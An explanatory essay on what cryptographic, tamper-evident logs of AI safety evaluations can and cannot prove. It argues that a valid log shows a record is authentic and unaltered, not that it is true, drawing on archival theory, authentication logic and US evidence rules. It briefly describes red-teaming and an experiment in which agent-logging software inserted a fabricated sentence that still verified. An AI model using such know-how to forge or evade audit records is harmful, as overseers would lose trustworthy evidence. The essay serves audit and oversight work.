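# What cryptographic records of AI safety work can and cannot prove

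## What is a signed, append-only log, and what would an AI developer record in it?

A signed, append-only log is a list of records that its keeper can extend but cannot secretly rewrite. The keeper signs each entry with a cryptographic key and, as the log grows, gives out short fingerprints of the whole log. Anyone who saved an earlier fingerprint can later check whether the entries it covered are still there, unchanged and in the same order. Public logs of this kind already hold the security certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Transparency.dev, a community of engineers who build such systems, lists bank transactions, access to health records and compliance paperwork as further uses in *Trust your data with a tamper-evident log*.

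Developers, meaning the companies that train the most capable AI models, also keep the results of their own safety tests, which outsiders have reason to care about. A developer could use a log to prove that it has not altered those results since a given day, but not that they were correct in the first place.

### Safety frameworks and safety evaluations

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, introduced the idea in 2023. Twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, had published frameworks by the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds. The most common thresholds cover help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the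 automation of AI research. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with such a framework.

A safety evaluation tests what a model can do, how it behaves or whether its safeguards work. Testers may send the model harmful requests and count the refusals, or give it hard tasks and count how many it completes. They may also try prompts meant to get past its safeguards, a practice called red-teaming. Kumari's November 2026 article, *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, reported that much of this work still happens inside the companies that build the models.

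Outsiders mostly have to take the developer's word for the results of its safety tests. Developers rarely publish the precise conditions of a test, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier AI Auditing* that readers usually cannot tell whether a developer softened or withheld a bad finding. There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of its safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so it gave a team from METR "employee-like access". OpenAI announced its own programme with four outside organisations a month later, and critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) complained that the assessors' access was narrow. Everyone outside these arrangements still depends on what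 the developer or its chosen assessors release.

### An invented test result

The following case is invented. A developer takes a checkpoint, which is a saved state of a model at one point in training, and sets it 200 tasks that call for a dangerous capability. Under the developer's safety framework, a model that solves 20% of them (40 tasks) must get extra safeguards before release. On 3 March the developer logs this entry:

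> test run on 1 March; 24 of 200 solved (12%); below threshold

Real thresholds are seldom this precise. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk, for instance, depends on whether a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, which no single percentage can settle. METR names xAI and Magic as the two companies that rely heavily on numerical benchmarks. The invented 20% leaves out much of the judgement involved, which makes the mechanics easier to follow.

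### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns data of any length into a string of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same output. Changing one character of the input gives an output that looks unrelated, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. Someone who has only a file's hash can therefore check, years later, whether a file they are given is the original.

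This lets a developer use a hash as a commitment, which is a value published now to fix data that will be revealed later. A hash alone may not hide a short, predictable record. The test above has only 201 possible scores, so an outsider who guessed the wording could hash all 201 versions and see which one matched. The usual remedy is to add a long random string to the entry before hashing it, and to reveal the string with the entry.

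The issuer of a digital signature, meaning the party who signs, holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. Software produces the signature from the private key and the entry's hash, and anyone with the public key can check it. A passing check shows that someone with access to the private key signed that exact entry, because changing even one character would make the check fail.

A signature protects a record from alteration by anyone except the issuer. The developer can sign "24 of 200" in March and "14 of 200" in June, and both signatures will be valid. A log is meant to make such a change detectable. Most current systems follow a design that goes back to *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009). Earlier schemes for authenticating stored data were mostly designed for a trustworthy author, but Crosby and Wallach assumed that the party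 writing and signing the log might cheat.

### What breaks when entry 2 changes

Suppose the invented developer's log holds four entries.

| Entry | Logged on | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 February | safety framework in force; extra safeguards at 20% |
| 2 | 3 March | test run on 1 March; 24 of 200 solved (12%); below threshold |
| 3 | 6 March | release review held |
| 4 | 12 March | model released |

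The simplest way to bind them together is a hash chain. Write $X_i$ for entry $i$, $H$ for the hash function and $\|$ for joining two pieces of data end to end. Each link is then

$$C_i = H(C_{i-1} \,\|\, X_i)$$

with nothing in the place of $C_0$. So $C_1$ is a hash of entry 1, $C_2$ is a hash of $C_1$ and entry 2 together, and so on up to $C_4$, which depends on every character of all four entries. $C_4$ is the log's latest fingerprint.

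In June, someone at the developer changes the 24 to 14 to make the model look safer. If they change nothing else, anyone who recomputes the chain will get a value for $C_2$ that doesn't match the stored one, and as a result $C_3$ and $C_4$ won't match either.

A more careful insider also recomputes $C_2$, $C_3$ and $C_4$ and signs everything again with the developer's key. Every link then fits and every signature is valid. Only a copy of an earlier fingerprint, held by someone the insider cannot influence, can expose the edit. That copy should also carry the developer's signature, or the developer could dismiss it as a fake.

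Cutting entries off the end of a log is even easier, because the remaining links need no repair. *PerceptFence* (2026), a design for AI assistants that watch a user's screen, includes such a chain, built with SHA-256. Its check detects edited and reordered entries, but it accepts a log with the last entries missing, and even an empty log. An outsider who holds $C_4$ would notice that a three-entry log is too short.

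Protection begins only when someone outside the developer receives a fingerprint of the log. If the developer writes an entry on 3 March and first sends a fingerprint to an auditor on 9 March, it has six days to reword the entry without leaving a trace.

### Merkle trees

A hash chain is inefficient for checking one entry in a long log, because the checker needs every link between that entry and the latest one. Crosby and Wallach calculated that proving a randomly chosen event was in a hash chain of 80 million events took an average of 40 million hashes, or about 800 megabytes. Their own data structure needed about 3 kilobytes.

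They built it on the Merkle tree, an older invention, in which hashes combine in pairs instead of in a line. For the four-entry log it looks like this:

```
          root
         /    \
        g      h
       / \    / \
      a   b  c   d
      |   |  |   |
      1   2  3   4
```

The letters a to d stand for the hashes of the four entries. The hash of a and b together is g, the hash of c and d together is h, and the hash of g and h together is the root, which is the fingerprint of the whole log. In practice, the software puts a 0 in front of each entry and a 1 in front of each pair before hashing, so that nobody can pass off an inner node of the tree as an entry. Changing the 24 to 14 alters b, and therefore g and the root, but leaves the other four hashes the same.

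This structure allows two kinds of proof, which Crosby and Wallach called membership and incremental proofs. They are now commonly called inclusion and consistency proofs, the names used in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the rules for website certificates that Laurie, Messeri and Stradling set out in 2021. Laurie and his colleagues describe their tree as "essentially the same" as Crosby and Wallach's from 2009.

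An **inclusion proof** shows that a particular entry is in the log. Take an auditor who holds the root and receives the text of entry 2. The developer supplies two hashes, a and h. The auditor then

1. hashes entry 2 to get b;
2. hashes a and b together to get g;
3. hashes g and h together, and compares the result with the root.

If they match, entry 2 was in the log when the developer issued that root. The auditor has seen only hashes derived from entries 1, 3 and 4, so those records stay confidential as long as the developer added the random strings.

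A **consistency proof** shows that the newer log extends the older one. Suppose the auditor saved the root on 9 March, when the log had three entries. That older tree had no d or h, so its root was the hash of g and c. The log now has four entries and a new root, and the developer supplies c, d and g. The auditor hashes g and c to recompute the old root, then hashes c and d to get h, and g and h to get the new root. If the results match the saved root and the log's new root, the auditor has confirmed, without reading them, that the first three entries are the same in both versions.

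The June forgery fails this check because altering entry 2 changes g in the new tree. The developer must supply a single value for g, but the original value reproduces only the old root and the altered value reproduces only the new one. To pass, the developer would have to find two different inputs with the same hash. Consistency proofs also stay small as the log grows. By the formula of Laurie and colleagues, a log with a million entries needs at most 21 hashes per proof.

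### Who has to hold the fingerprint

A developer could still deceive people by keeping two logs, one that records 24 for the regulator and one that records 14 for customers. Each log would pass every test on its own, and each audience could receive valid consistency proofs for months. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log's operator can evade their checks this way, and they leave the solution to other work.

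Outsiders can detect this by comparing the signed roots they hold. Two roots for the same number of entries should be identical, and if they differ, the developer's signatures on both are evidence against it. Crosby and Wallach suggested that either auditors share fingerprints with each other or the log's keeper publish each one where everyone sees the same copy. For a related timestamping service, they had a newspaper in mind. Their scheme needs at least one honest auditor who asks for the proofs. If the keeper knows that nobody will ever check a particular fingerprint, it can tamper freely with whatever that fingerprint covers.

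### What a developer would put in the log

An AI developer would most obviously log its evaluation results. Changes to the safety framework, decisions to release a model, exceptions to the rules and incident reports also belong in the log, because a score means little without the rule that applied on the day and the decision that followed. Bulky or secret material can stay outside the log. For example, the developer can log only the hash of a file of test transcripts and produce the file when an auditor asks for it. The invented entry of 3 March doesn't include a hash of any file, only one line of text and a signature.

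Existing logs can easily handle these records. The 2009 prototype handled 1,750 events a second on a single processor core, so it would need no more than about a second to log a year of a developer's evaluation results. Even a plain hash chain would be enough at that volume. Trees become useful when automated systems write the entries. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) describes one such case, a Merkle log for the decisions of software that enforces rules on AI systems, and does not claim that the logging technique is new.

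A developer could start a log of signed test results in an afternoon. Brundage and colleagues put tamper-evident logging only at the highest of their four levels of audit assurance, which they considered infeasible in January 2026, but they mean much broader logging. It would cover a developer's entire infrastructure and be combined with verified hardware and unannounced inspections, so that auditors could rule out deliberate deception.

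In Crosby and Wallach's 2009 model, clients submit events and a separate logger stores them. Crosby and Wallach distrusted the logger completely but trusted the clients to submit events correctly, noting in passing that a malicious client "could insert garbage". The invented case lacks this separation, because the same company ran the test, wrote and signed the entry, and keeps the log.

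## What does a valid log prove, and why does the proof stop short of truth?

Suppose an auditor receives the developer's entry of 3 March with everything a log can supply: the signature, an inclusion proof, a consistency proof that links today's log to a fingerprint the auditor saved earlier, and a timestamp from an outside service. The auditor runs every check, and every check passes. Four conclusions follow:

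1. Someone with access to the developer's private key signed this exact text.
2. The text existed by the date on the timestamp. Without a timestamp, the auditor can say only that it existed by the day a fingerprint covering it first reached an outsider.
3. The text entered the log before the entries that come after it.
4. Nobody has changed the text since that timestamp or fingerprint.

These conclusions depend on several assumptions. A valid signature shows that someone with the key signed the log. To conclude that the developer signed it, the auditor must know that the key belongs to the developer and that nobody has stolen it, because a thief's signature looks exactly like the owner's. The dates are only as accurate as the clock of whoever issued the timestamp. All of the conclusions also require that the hash function and the signature scheme remain unbroken.

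Granted those premises, the results are strong enough to expose the June forgery. But none of the four conclusions is about the test.

### Why a false entry passes

The auditor's software is a function with five inputs:

$$V(\text{text},\ \text{signature},\ \text{public key},\ \text{log proof},\ \text{fingerprint}) \rightarrow \text{accept or reject}$$

The inputs to $V$ include neither the test nor the model. Suppose the model solved 24 of the 200 tasks and the developer wrote 24. Now suppose it solved 44, enough to require extra safeguards, and the developer still wrote 24. If the developer signs and logs the same text with the same key, $V$ receives the same five inputs in both cases and returns the same result. A stronger signature scheme would make no difference, because the two cases differ only in how many tasks the model actually solved, which is not an input to $V$.

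Zhao (2026) proves a general version of this in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. Zhao calls a rule for judging records sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one. Suppose two possible histories leave the same records, but the claim is true in only one of them. A sound rule must then return "undecidable" in both, since either of the other verdicts would be wrong in one of the histories. Zhao's examples are claims about deployed AI agents, such as "a person approves every external email", and Zhao assumes that the audited party may omit actions from its records but never invents any. The proof of this result doesn't use that assumption, so the result also applies to invented test scores.

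The same argument works in terms of probability. A likelihood ratio compares how probable some evidence is if a claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false. For a developer that is willing to sign the false text, a valid entry is equally probable either way:

$$\frac{P(\text{valid} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{valid} \mid \text{false})} = \frac{1}{1} = 1$$

Updating on evidence means multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio. An outsider who puts the odds that the reported score is correct at 4 to 1 should keep them at 4 to 1 after checking the signature.

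The ratio rises above 1 if the issuer might refuse to sign a false entry. Suppose the employee who holds the key would sign every true entry but refuse half of the false ones. The ratio is then 1 divided by 0.5, or 2, and the odds rise from 4:1 to 8:1, or from 80% to about 89%. The signature is now evidence about the test, but only because of what the outsider knows about that employee. The cryptography is the same as before, and an outsider who doesn't know who holds the key has no grounds for using a ratio of 2.

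Software can check an entry's text as well as its signature. It could reject an entry that gives 24 of 200 as 21%, or one whose score disagrees with a transcript file whose hash is in the same log. Such checks are worth having because they catch careless falsehoods. However, they only compare things the developer supplied, so a developer can pass them all by keeping its false claims consistent.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried a small version of this on the software that runs an AI agent and records what it does. In 14 runs, they made the software add a sentence that the model never produced, and the software's hash chain verified every time.

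### What the internet standard promises

Engineers who design logs for signed statements accept this limit. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach behind the certificate logs to signed statements about any kind of product. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published it in March 2026 as RFC 9943. The document deals mainly with software, for which the statements might be lists of components, vulnerability scans, test results or release approvals. An AI developer's evaluation results would fit the format easily.

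In this design a transparency service keeps the log, and issuers send it their statements. To register one, the service

1. authenticates whoever is submitting the statement;
2. verifies the issuer's signature and checks that the required identifying fields are there;
3. applies its own registration policy, which it must itself publish in the log;
4. adds the statement to the log and returns a receipt, which is a signed inclusion proof.

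The service doesn't have to inspect a statement's content, though it may if its policy calls for it. Birkholz and colleagues treat statements as opaque to the service, and an issuer may encrypt a statement or submit only a hash, so the service can issue a valid receipt for content it cannot read.

Birkholz and colleagues list falsified test results among the attacks on software supply chains. Registration would expose a result that someone altered after the issuer signed it. They don't claim that it protects against a result that was already false at signing, and they write that "registering a Statement only proves it was produced by an Issuer". They also allow different issuers to register conflicting statements about the same product. If the developer registers 24 of 200 and an outside assessor registers 44 of 200 for the same run, both will hold valid receipts, and at least one of them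 is wrong. The standard leaves outsiders to decide which issuer to trust.

Birkholz and colleagues write that transparency "does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers, but it holds them accountable". Suppose a developer signs and logs a report of 24 solved tasks, and transcripts surface in August that show 44. The developer cannot then claim that it had reported 44 all along. It can register a correction that supersedes the old entry, but the signed 24 stays in the log. The discrepancy comes to light only if someone finds the transcripts, however, and the standard does not set penalties or establish whether the prospect of exposure makes developers more honest.

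The signing key is a weak point in accountability. A developer embarrassed by an old entry could claim that a thief had signed it with a stolen key, and the log alone could not disprove this. Birkholz and colleagues require issuers to protect their keys carefully and stress that issuers should announce any compromise, but leave the methods for revoking a stolen key to other documents.

### A thousand records

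How much a log helps depends on when the records become false. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 signed safety records, 80 were false when their authors wrote them, someone falsified another 40 later, and the rest are true. Without a log, an outsider who picks a record at random has a 12% chance of picking a false one.

A perfect log exposes the 40 altered records and passes everything else.

| Kind of record | Number | Pass the checks | Fail the checks |
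|---|---|---|---|
| True | 880 | 880 | 0 |
| False when written | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Falsified later | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 960 | 40 |

Of the 960 records that pass, 80 (8.3%) are false, compared with 12% of all records. Every true record passes, as do two thirds of the false ones (80 of 120), so the likelihood ratio for the whole set is 1.5. Passing raises the odds that a record is true from about 7.3:1 to 11:1.

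The whole improvement comes from rejecting the 40 records that were falsified later. The log would have rejected all 120 false records if they had all been falsified later, but none if they had all been false from the start, and the share would have stayed at 12%. An outsider therefore learns little from a log's detection rate without knowing what proportion of the false records were falsified later. That proportion may also change once a log is in place, because someone who knows that later edits will be detected has a reason to enter the false number at the start.

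*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) reports a detection rate of this sort for a small software library of the same name, which keeps a hash-chained record of how an organisation used AI or transformed data to reach a conclusion. Nakrani built fresh chains and then edited, reordered, deleted or inserted events, with 500 trials of each type of change, and the check caught all 2,000 changes. As Nakrani acknowledges, the hash chain guarantees this result, so the trials confirm only that the code works as designed. The trials also did not include an insider who recomputes the whole chain. AuditWeave cannot yet detect such a rewrite because it does not send its fingerprints to any outside party.

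All 2,000 trials resemble the 40 records in the invented set. None resembles the 80, because Nakrani assumes that events are "recorded honestly at capture time" and does not try to verify what the recorder captured. This assumption matters even for features that look like hard evidence. AuditWeave can store the hash of a source document next to a decision, and Nakrani describes this as proof of which exact bytes informed the decision. That is true if the recorder was honest, but otherwise the hash proves only which document the recorder named.

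Papers on comparable logs for AI agents describe similar limits. The guarantee in *NovaFabric* (2026) covers what the system observed during a run and any later change to that record, but users must still trust the part of the system that captures the events. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) also does not guarantee that every event reaches the log.

### What a timestamp dates

A timestamp can show that the invented entry existed by a certain date, but not that the test ran on the date the entry gives. Suppose an outside timestamping service received the entry's hash on 3 March and signed the hash together with that date. If the service's clock was right, the text existed by 3 March. The service did not check the entry's claim that the test was run on 1 March, or its figure of 24.

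*Recommendation for Digital Signature Timeliness* (Barker, 2009), written as guidance for US federal agencies, examines what various arrangements can show about when a message was signed. Barker notes that a signing time written into the message proves nothing about when the signing happened unless there is reason to trust the source of the time. Barker's remedy is a trusted timestamp authority, an outside body that signs statements of the current time.

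The developer can use such an authority in two ways. It can obtain a timestamp of 2 March, put it inside the entry and sign the two together. The signature must then be later than the timestamp, although, as Barker notes, the developer may have written the text earlier. It can also send the finished, signed entry to the authority and receive a timestamp of 3 March, which shows that the signature existed by then. With both, an outsider knows that

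$$\text{2 March} \le \text{time of signing} \le \text{3 March}$$

An auditor can send the developer a fresh random string to include in the signed text. The developer could not have signed the string before receiving it, so this sets the earliest possible time of signing without relying on an authority.

All of this shows when the signature was made, but the developer might have run the test on 1 March, as it stated, or in January on an older checkpoint, or not at all. NIST (2025), the US standards agency that issued Barker's guidance, has proposed withdrawing it, saying that outside standards bodies have developed more relevant material, but the reasoning about before and after does not depend on the guidance's official status.

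Even "the text existed by 3 March" can mislead. On that day, a developer could have a timestamping service stamp 201 entries, one for each possible score, each with a random string to hide its contents. The developer could then run the test in April, reveal the entry with the matching score and keep the other 200 secret. The revealed text would have existed by 3 March, weeks before the result it reports. This is harder to hide in a log than with a timestamping service that keeps no public record, because anyone who knows the log's length can see that it suddenly grew by 201 entries.

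Birkholz and colleagues warn that readers cannot assume that statements entered the log in the order their issuers signed them, unless the log's policy says so. In the invented log, the test result comes just before the release review, which shows that the developer logged the result first. But the review could have taken place in February, and somebody could have written the test entry afterwards to fit the reviewers' decision.

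To date the test, an auditor needs an event that must have happened before it. If the auditor writes 200 new tasks and gives them to the developer on 1 March, any genuine result on those tasks must come after the handover. This evidence depends on the auditor's control of the tasks, and it cannot show that a result is genuine, because the developer could make up a score without running the test.

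### From "the developer said it" to "it is true"

Computer scientists have long distinguished between who sent a message and how much the sender should be trusted. Lampson and colleagues, in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, describe authentication as answering the question "Who said this?" and treat the speaker's permissions as a separate matter. Burrows, Abadi and Needham (1990), in *A Logic of Authentication*, wrote down the steps that lead from receiving a message to believing what it says. They used this logic to look for errors in the protocols computers use to identify each other, and found redundancies and security flaws in published ones.

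Let $A$ be the auditor, $D$ the developer and $X$ the statement that the model solved 24 of 200 tasks. Three of their rules matter here:

- The message-meaning rule: if $A$ believes that a public key is $D$'s, and sees $X$ signed with the matching private key, then $A$ may believe that $D$ said $X$.
- The nonce-verification rule: if $A$ believes that $D$ said $X$, and that $X$ is fresh, then $A$ may believe that $D$ believes $X$. Fresh means that nobody sent $X$ before the current exchange, and a nonce is a value, such as a random string, that people include in a message to prove this.
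- The jurisdiction rule: if $A$ believes that $D$ believes $X$, and that $D$ controls $X$, then $A$ may believe $X$. To control a statement, in this logic, is to be an authority on it whose word others should trust.

A signed log entry lets the auditor apply the message-meaning rule, and a random string from the auditor can establish freshness. But the nonce-verification rule, which goes from what $D$ said to what $D$ believes, also relies on an assumption that Burrows and colleagues built into the logic, that all participants believe the messages they send. They said that they did not try to deal with untrustworthy participants.

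Abadi and Tuttle (1991), in *A Semantics for a Logic of Authentication*, took that assumption out. They objected that some reasonable protocols require a computer to forward messages it does not necessarily believe, and that honesty has no clear definition in general. In their version, freshness shows only that $D$ has said $X$ recently, for which they use the present tense, "says". One axiom then leads from the statement to the fact:

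$$(D \text{ controls } X)\ \wedge\ (D \text{ says } X)\ \rightarrow\ X$$

Without the premise that $D$ controls $X$, the auditor can't conclude anything about how many tasks the model solved, and the axiom doesn't specify when to accept that premise. Anyone who accepts it has already agreed to take the developer's word on $X$, but whether to do so is what the auditor was trying to decide.

The premise is usually easy to grant for the protocols that Burrows and colleagues studied. In a typical case, a server generates encryption keys for other computers, which have already agreed to rely on it for good keys. An AI developer reporting on its own model probably knows better than anyone how the test went, but it has a reason to report a low score, because a high one would require it to add safeguards before release. Authority in the logic's sense requires both knowledge and trustworthiness, and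 a valid signature is not evidence of either.

An auditor can accept the premise for some entries but not others. In Entry 1 of the invented log, the developer states that its safety framework is in force and requires extra safeguards at 20%. Because the developer writes its own framework, its signed statement is nearly conclusive evidence of the threshold it has adopted. In Entry 2, the developer states that the model solved 24 of 200 tasks. Whether that is true depends on what the model did in the test, regardless of what the developer signed.

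## How do archives, courts and blockchain users separate an authentic record from a true one?

Archivists call a record authentic if it is what it claims to be, and reliable if people can trust it as a statement of the facts. A valid log is strong evidence that an entry is authentic but weak evidence that it is reliable. Luciana Duranti, a professor of archival studies, set out the distinction in *Reliability and Authenticity* (1995), when offices were beginning to protect electronic records with digital seals and timestamps. She worried that they were carefully preserving records that nobody should have trusted in the first place. US courts and the people who proposed putting land registries on blockchains have faced the same problem.

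### What makes a record reliable

Duranti calls a record reliable if people can treat it as the fact it records. For example, officials can treat a reliable certificate of citizenship as the fact that its holder is a citizen. She names only two sources of reliability, both in how the record is made.

A record's reliability depends on how complete its form is and how well its creation is controlled. The form is complete when the record has every element that the surrounding legal and social system requires before it can have consequences. The most common elements are a date and a signature, and the signature makes a person responsible for the content. To control how records are created, an organisation may have rules on who can sign which records, whether several people must record the same fact, whether a report must go to different recipients at the same time, and how staff route and file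 the result. Records are more reliable when these rules are more detailed and the routine is more settled.

Proof of authenticity shows that nobody has manipulated or replaced a record since it was completed. It does not make the record any more reliable than it was at that moment. Duranti applied this to electronic messages, arguing that if someone writes one with no set form and no controls, sealing or timestamping it makes it an authentic record but not a reliable one.

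Duranti compared two memos from a manager to an employee. The manager signs one by hand and sends it through the records office, and emails the other directly to the employee without copying anyone else. Both are originals, but she thought the employee could safely act on the first but needed to check the second. A copy can be more reliable than its original. In Roman towns, municipal officials transcribed private agreements into public registers, and this public procedure made the copies highly reliable.

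Duranti calls a record "genuine" if its content is true, and writes that literate societies generally presume a record to be genuine if it is both reliable and authentic. This presumption can be wrong, because an official can follow every rule and still write down something false.

### The developer's entry by Duranti's standards

Duranti also listed what users need to know about how a record was made. Someone must have made it under controlled circumstances in the regular workflow, and within a reasonable time after the events it describes. That person must have been competent to make that specific record and had either a duty to make it accurate or a direct interest in doing so. The invented entry of 3 March, which reports 24 of 200 tasks solved, meets some of these conditions better than others.

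An entry is a product of regular workflow if the developer's test software writes one after every run, but not if an employee typed it in after seeing a good score. The text and the signature would look the same either way, so to tell the difference, an outsider would have to see the developer's written procedure and some evidence that staff follow it.

The timing looks good because the developer logged the entry two days after the stated test date, but the outsider can't confirm that date.

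Competence is harder to judge. The developer signed the entry with its key, but the key doesn't identify who ran the test or show whether they knew how to run it. *Concepts, Principles, and Methods for the Management of Electronic Records* (Duranti, 2001) argues that a digital signature is a seal, which someone attaches to a finished record to protect it. A signature in the older sense makes a person answerable for the content. By that standard, the developer has sealed its entry but nobody has signed it. The developer could improve the record by naming the employee who ran the test and the one who checked the score.

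The entry does worst on the last condition, which Duranti says either a duty or an interest can satisfy. The developer's interest favours a low score, so only a duty remains. A duty the developer imposes on its own staff is only as strong as its willingness to enforce it when the truth is inconvenient. A law or contract that penalises false entries would count for more. Accepting a duty alone seems too generous when everyone who could enforce it would benefit from a breach.

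The entry is also incomplete in form, because it doesn't identify the checkpoint, the set of tasks or the number of attempts the model had at each one. Duranti's 2001 article recommends standard templates, limits on who may write which records, and software that prompts the competent person for the right record at the right time. These measures would help a developer avoid careless errors, but they would do less to stop one that wanted a false record, because the developer controls both the procedure and the key.

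Duranti describes a case in which the procedure was missing. In 1996, a commission investigating the deployment of Canadian forces to Somalia examined the logs of the National Defence Operation Centre, a database of messages from the country's forces abroad. The commission found empty entries and missing and duplicate serial numbers, and it suspected tampering. Investigators found no evidence of tampering but couldn't rule it out. The centre had no standard operating procedures for the log, its security was ineffective, nobody audited the system, and staff tended to bypass it because it was awkward to use. The commission concluded that the logs were not a reliable record. A tamper-evident log, with fingerprints held by outsiders, could have shown whether anyone had altered the entries later, but it would not have supplied the missing information or made staff use the system.

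If a developer cannot disown a false entry in its log, the entry is useful to anyone who later finds the test transcripts. Duranti's 1995 claim that "authentic, unreliable records are of no use to present and future users" is therefore too strong for such a log. US evidence law has a rule that helps the person who finds the transcripts use the false entry.

### What a court accepts as authentic

US federal courts deal with authenticity and truth under different rules. Rule 901 of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* requires a party that offers an item to produce enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what the party claims it is. Rule 902 lists items that need no outside evidence of authenticity, such as public documents bearing an official seal.

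Since December 2017, the list of self-authenticating evidence in US Federal Rule of Evidence 902 has included two kinds of electronic record. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process, if a qualified person certifies that the process produces an accurate result. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, if a qualified person certifies that the copy is identical to the original, usually by comparing hashes. A developer could probably use these rules to authenticate its log entries without calling a witness.

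Despite the words "accurate result", a certification can establish only that a record is authentic, not that its contents are accurate. The judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafted both provisions, says this in its notes to *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* (2016) and leaves the other side free to raise every other objection. If someone certifies a spreadsheet, "the authentication establishes only that the output came from the computer", and an opponent can still argue that the information in it is unreliable. If someone certifies a copy of a hard drive, a criminal defendant can still deny having put the data there. If a certified spreadsheet showed 24 in the score column, the developer's opponents could still argue that the true number was 44.

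The committee also narrowed the "ancient documents" exception, which let courts admit a statement as evidence of the facts it described if the document was authentic and at least 20 years old. The committee agreed with critics that an authentic document may still contain unreliable statements, and remarked that a document "does not magically become reliable" after 20 years. It had tolerated the exception because lawyers seldom used it. But computers can store vast amounts of information for 20 years, and the committee feared that courts would admit unreliable electronic records under the exception. It first proposed abolishing the exception, but limited it to documents from before 1998 after objections from lawyers who needed old papers for cases about pollution or slow-developing diseases.

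### When a court accepts a record as evidence of the facts

Courts exclude even an authentic document if it is hearsay, unless an exception applies. Hearsay is a statement made outside the current trial or hearing and offered as evidence that what it asserts is true.

Whether the developer's entry is hearsay therefore depends on who offers it and why. If the developer offers it to prove that the model solved 24 tasks, it is hearsay. If someone suing the developer offers it to show only that the developer reported 24 on 3 March, it is not hearsay, because the truth of the number doesn't matter for that purpose. A signed log is excellent evidence of what the developer reported and when. If the developer had logged a damaging 44, its opponent could offer that entry to prove the model solved 44 tasks, because the rules don't count an opposing party's own statements as hearsay.

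For the developer's own use, the most promising route is the exception for business records in Rule 803(6). It grew out of the common law's "shop book" rule, according to *§ 33.10 Business Records*, and rests partly on the idea that people whose job is to keep records have a duty to keep them accurately. The exception applies under these conditions:

- someone with knowledge of the event made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time;
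- the organisation kept the record in the course of a regular activity, and making such records was its regular practice;
- a custodian or other qualified person confirms all this, in testimony or in a certificate;
- the opponent does not show that the source, the method or the circumstances indicate a lack of trustworthiness.

These conditions are close to Duranti's, and none of them concerns cryptography. A certificate that the hash matches doesn't satisfy them. The committee says a party must establish any hearsay exception separately.

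Archivists have a related idea called naturalness, which the archival scholar Victoria Lemieux explains in *Blockchain and Distributed Ledgers as Trusted Recordkeeping Systems* (2017). People usually make records to get their work done, not to spread an opinion, so they write them without much thought for an audience. Lemieux connects this to the business-records exception. This reasoning counts against a safety log that the developer keeps mainly to reassure outsiders. An engineer's message to a colleague complaining that the scoring script is broken may be better evidence about the test than the polished log entry, even if nobody signed or logged the message.

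Rule 803(6) works best for records that people make. The hearsay rules define a statement as a person's assertion, so an entry that test software writes by itself may not be hearsay. If it isn't, the party offering it doesn't need to meet the exception's conditions. According to National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026), a party offering AI-generated evidence in a civil case currently has to show only that it is relevant and authentic, usually without a real hearing on its reliability.

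The advisory committee proposed a new Rule 707 to close this gap. Machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness would have to meet the standard for expert testimony if the same evidence would count as expert testimony coming from a witness. The party offering it would have to show that the output rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and that those methods fit the facts of the case. Critics quoted in National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* objected that the rule could cover routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage, and that only wealthy parties could afford the experts. In June 2026 the committee's parent body sent the proposal back for further study.

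The committee is treating faked recordings separately, as a problem of authenticity. Its draft Rule 901(c), described in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026), would first require the opponent to produce enough evidence to support a finding that an item is a deepfake. The party offering the item would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic. The committee held expert panels on both drafts in October 2026, and Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reported that its members seemed split. In a survey of 931 judges, only 15 had reported a deepfake challenge.

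A court can admit a record without finding it to be true. A judge or jury decides how much weight to give it after the other side has had a chance to challenge it. Someone who reads a developer's log outside court has neither that challenge nor a judge or jury's assessment to rely on.

### A land registry on a blockchain

A blockchain is a log that many computers hold copies of. The computers follow shared rules about which entries to add, so a single keeper can't change past entries unnoticed. This makes a blockchain a strong choice for holding another log's fingerprint, although the protection is weaker if one organisation controls most of the computers.

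In May 2015 the government of Honduras announced that it would use a blockchain land registry from Factom, a Texas company. Factom's president said officials had been able to get into the country's land database and give themselves beachfront properties (SiliconANGLE, 2015).

Lemieux (2016), in *Trusting records*, compared the blockchain system proposed for Honduras with international standards for managing and preserving records. She worked from public documents and could assess only the system's design, because it was still a proposal that Honduras might never carry out. She found that a blockchain could help protect the integrity of the records in the near term, if its operators also got ordinary security right. It would not guarantee that the information was reliable in the first place, and it had several limitations for keeping trustworthy records over the long term.

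In a case like the beachfront fraud, an official who secretly changed the owner's name on an old blockchain entry would be caught when other copies of the log didn't match. But an official with the authority to register sales could instead use a forged contract to enter a new transfer from the owner to himself, and the blockchain would preserve that transfer just as it would an honest one.

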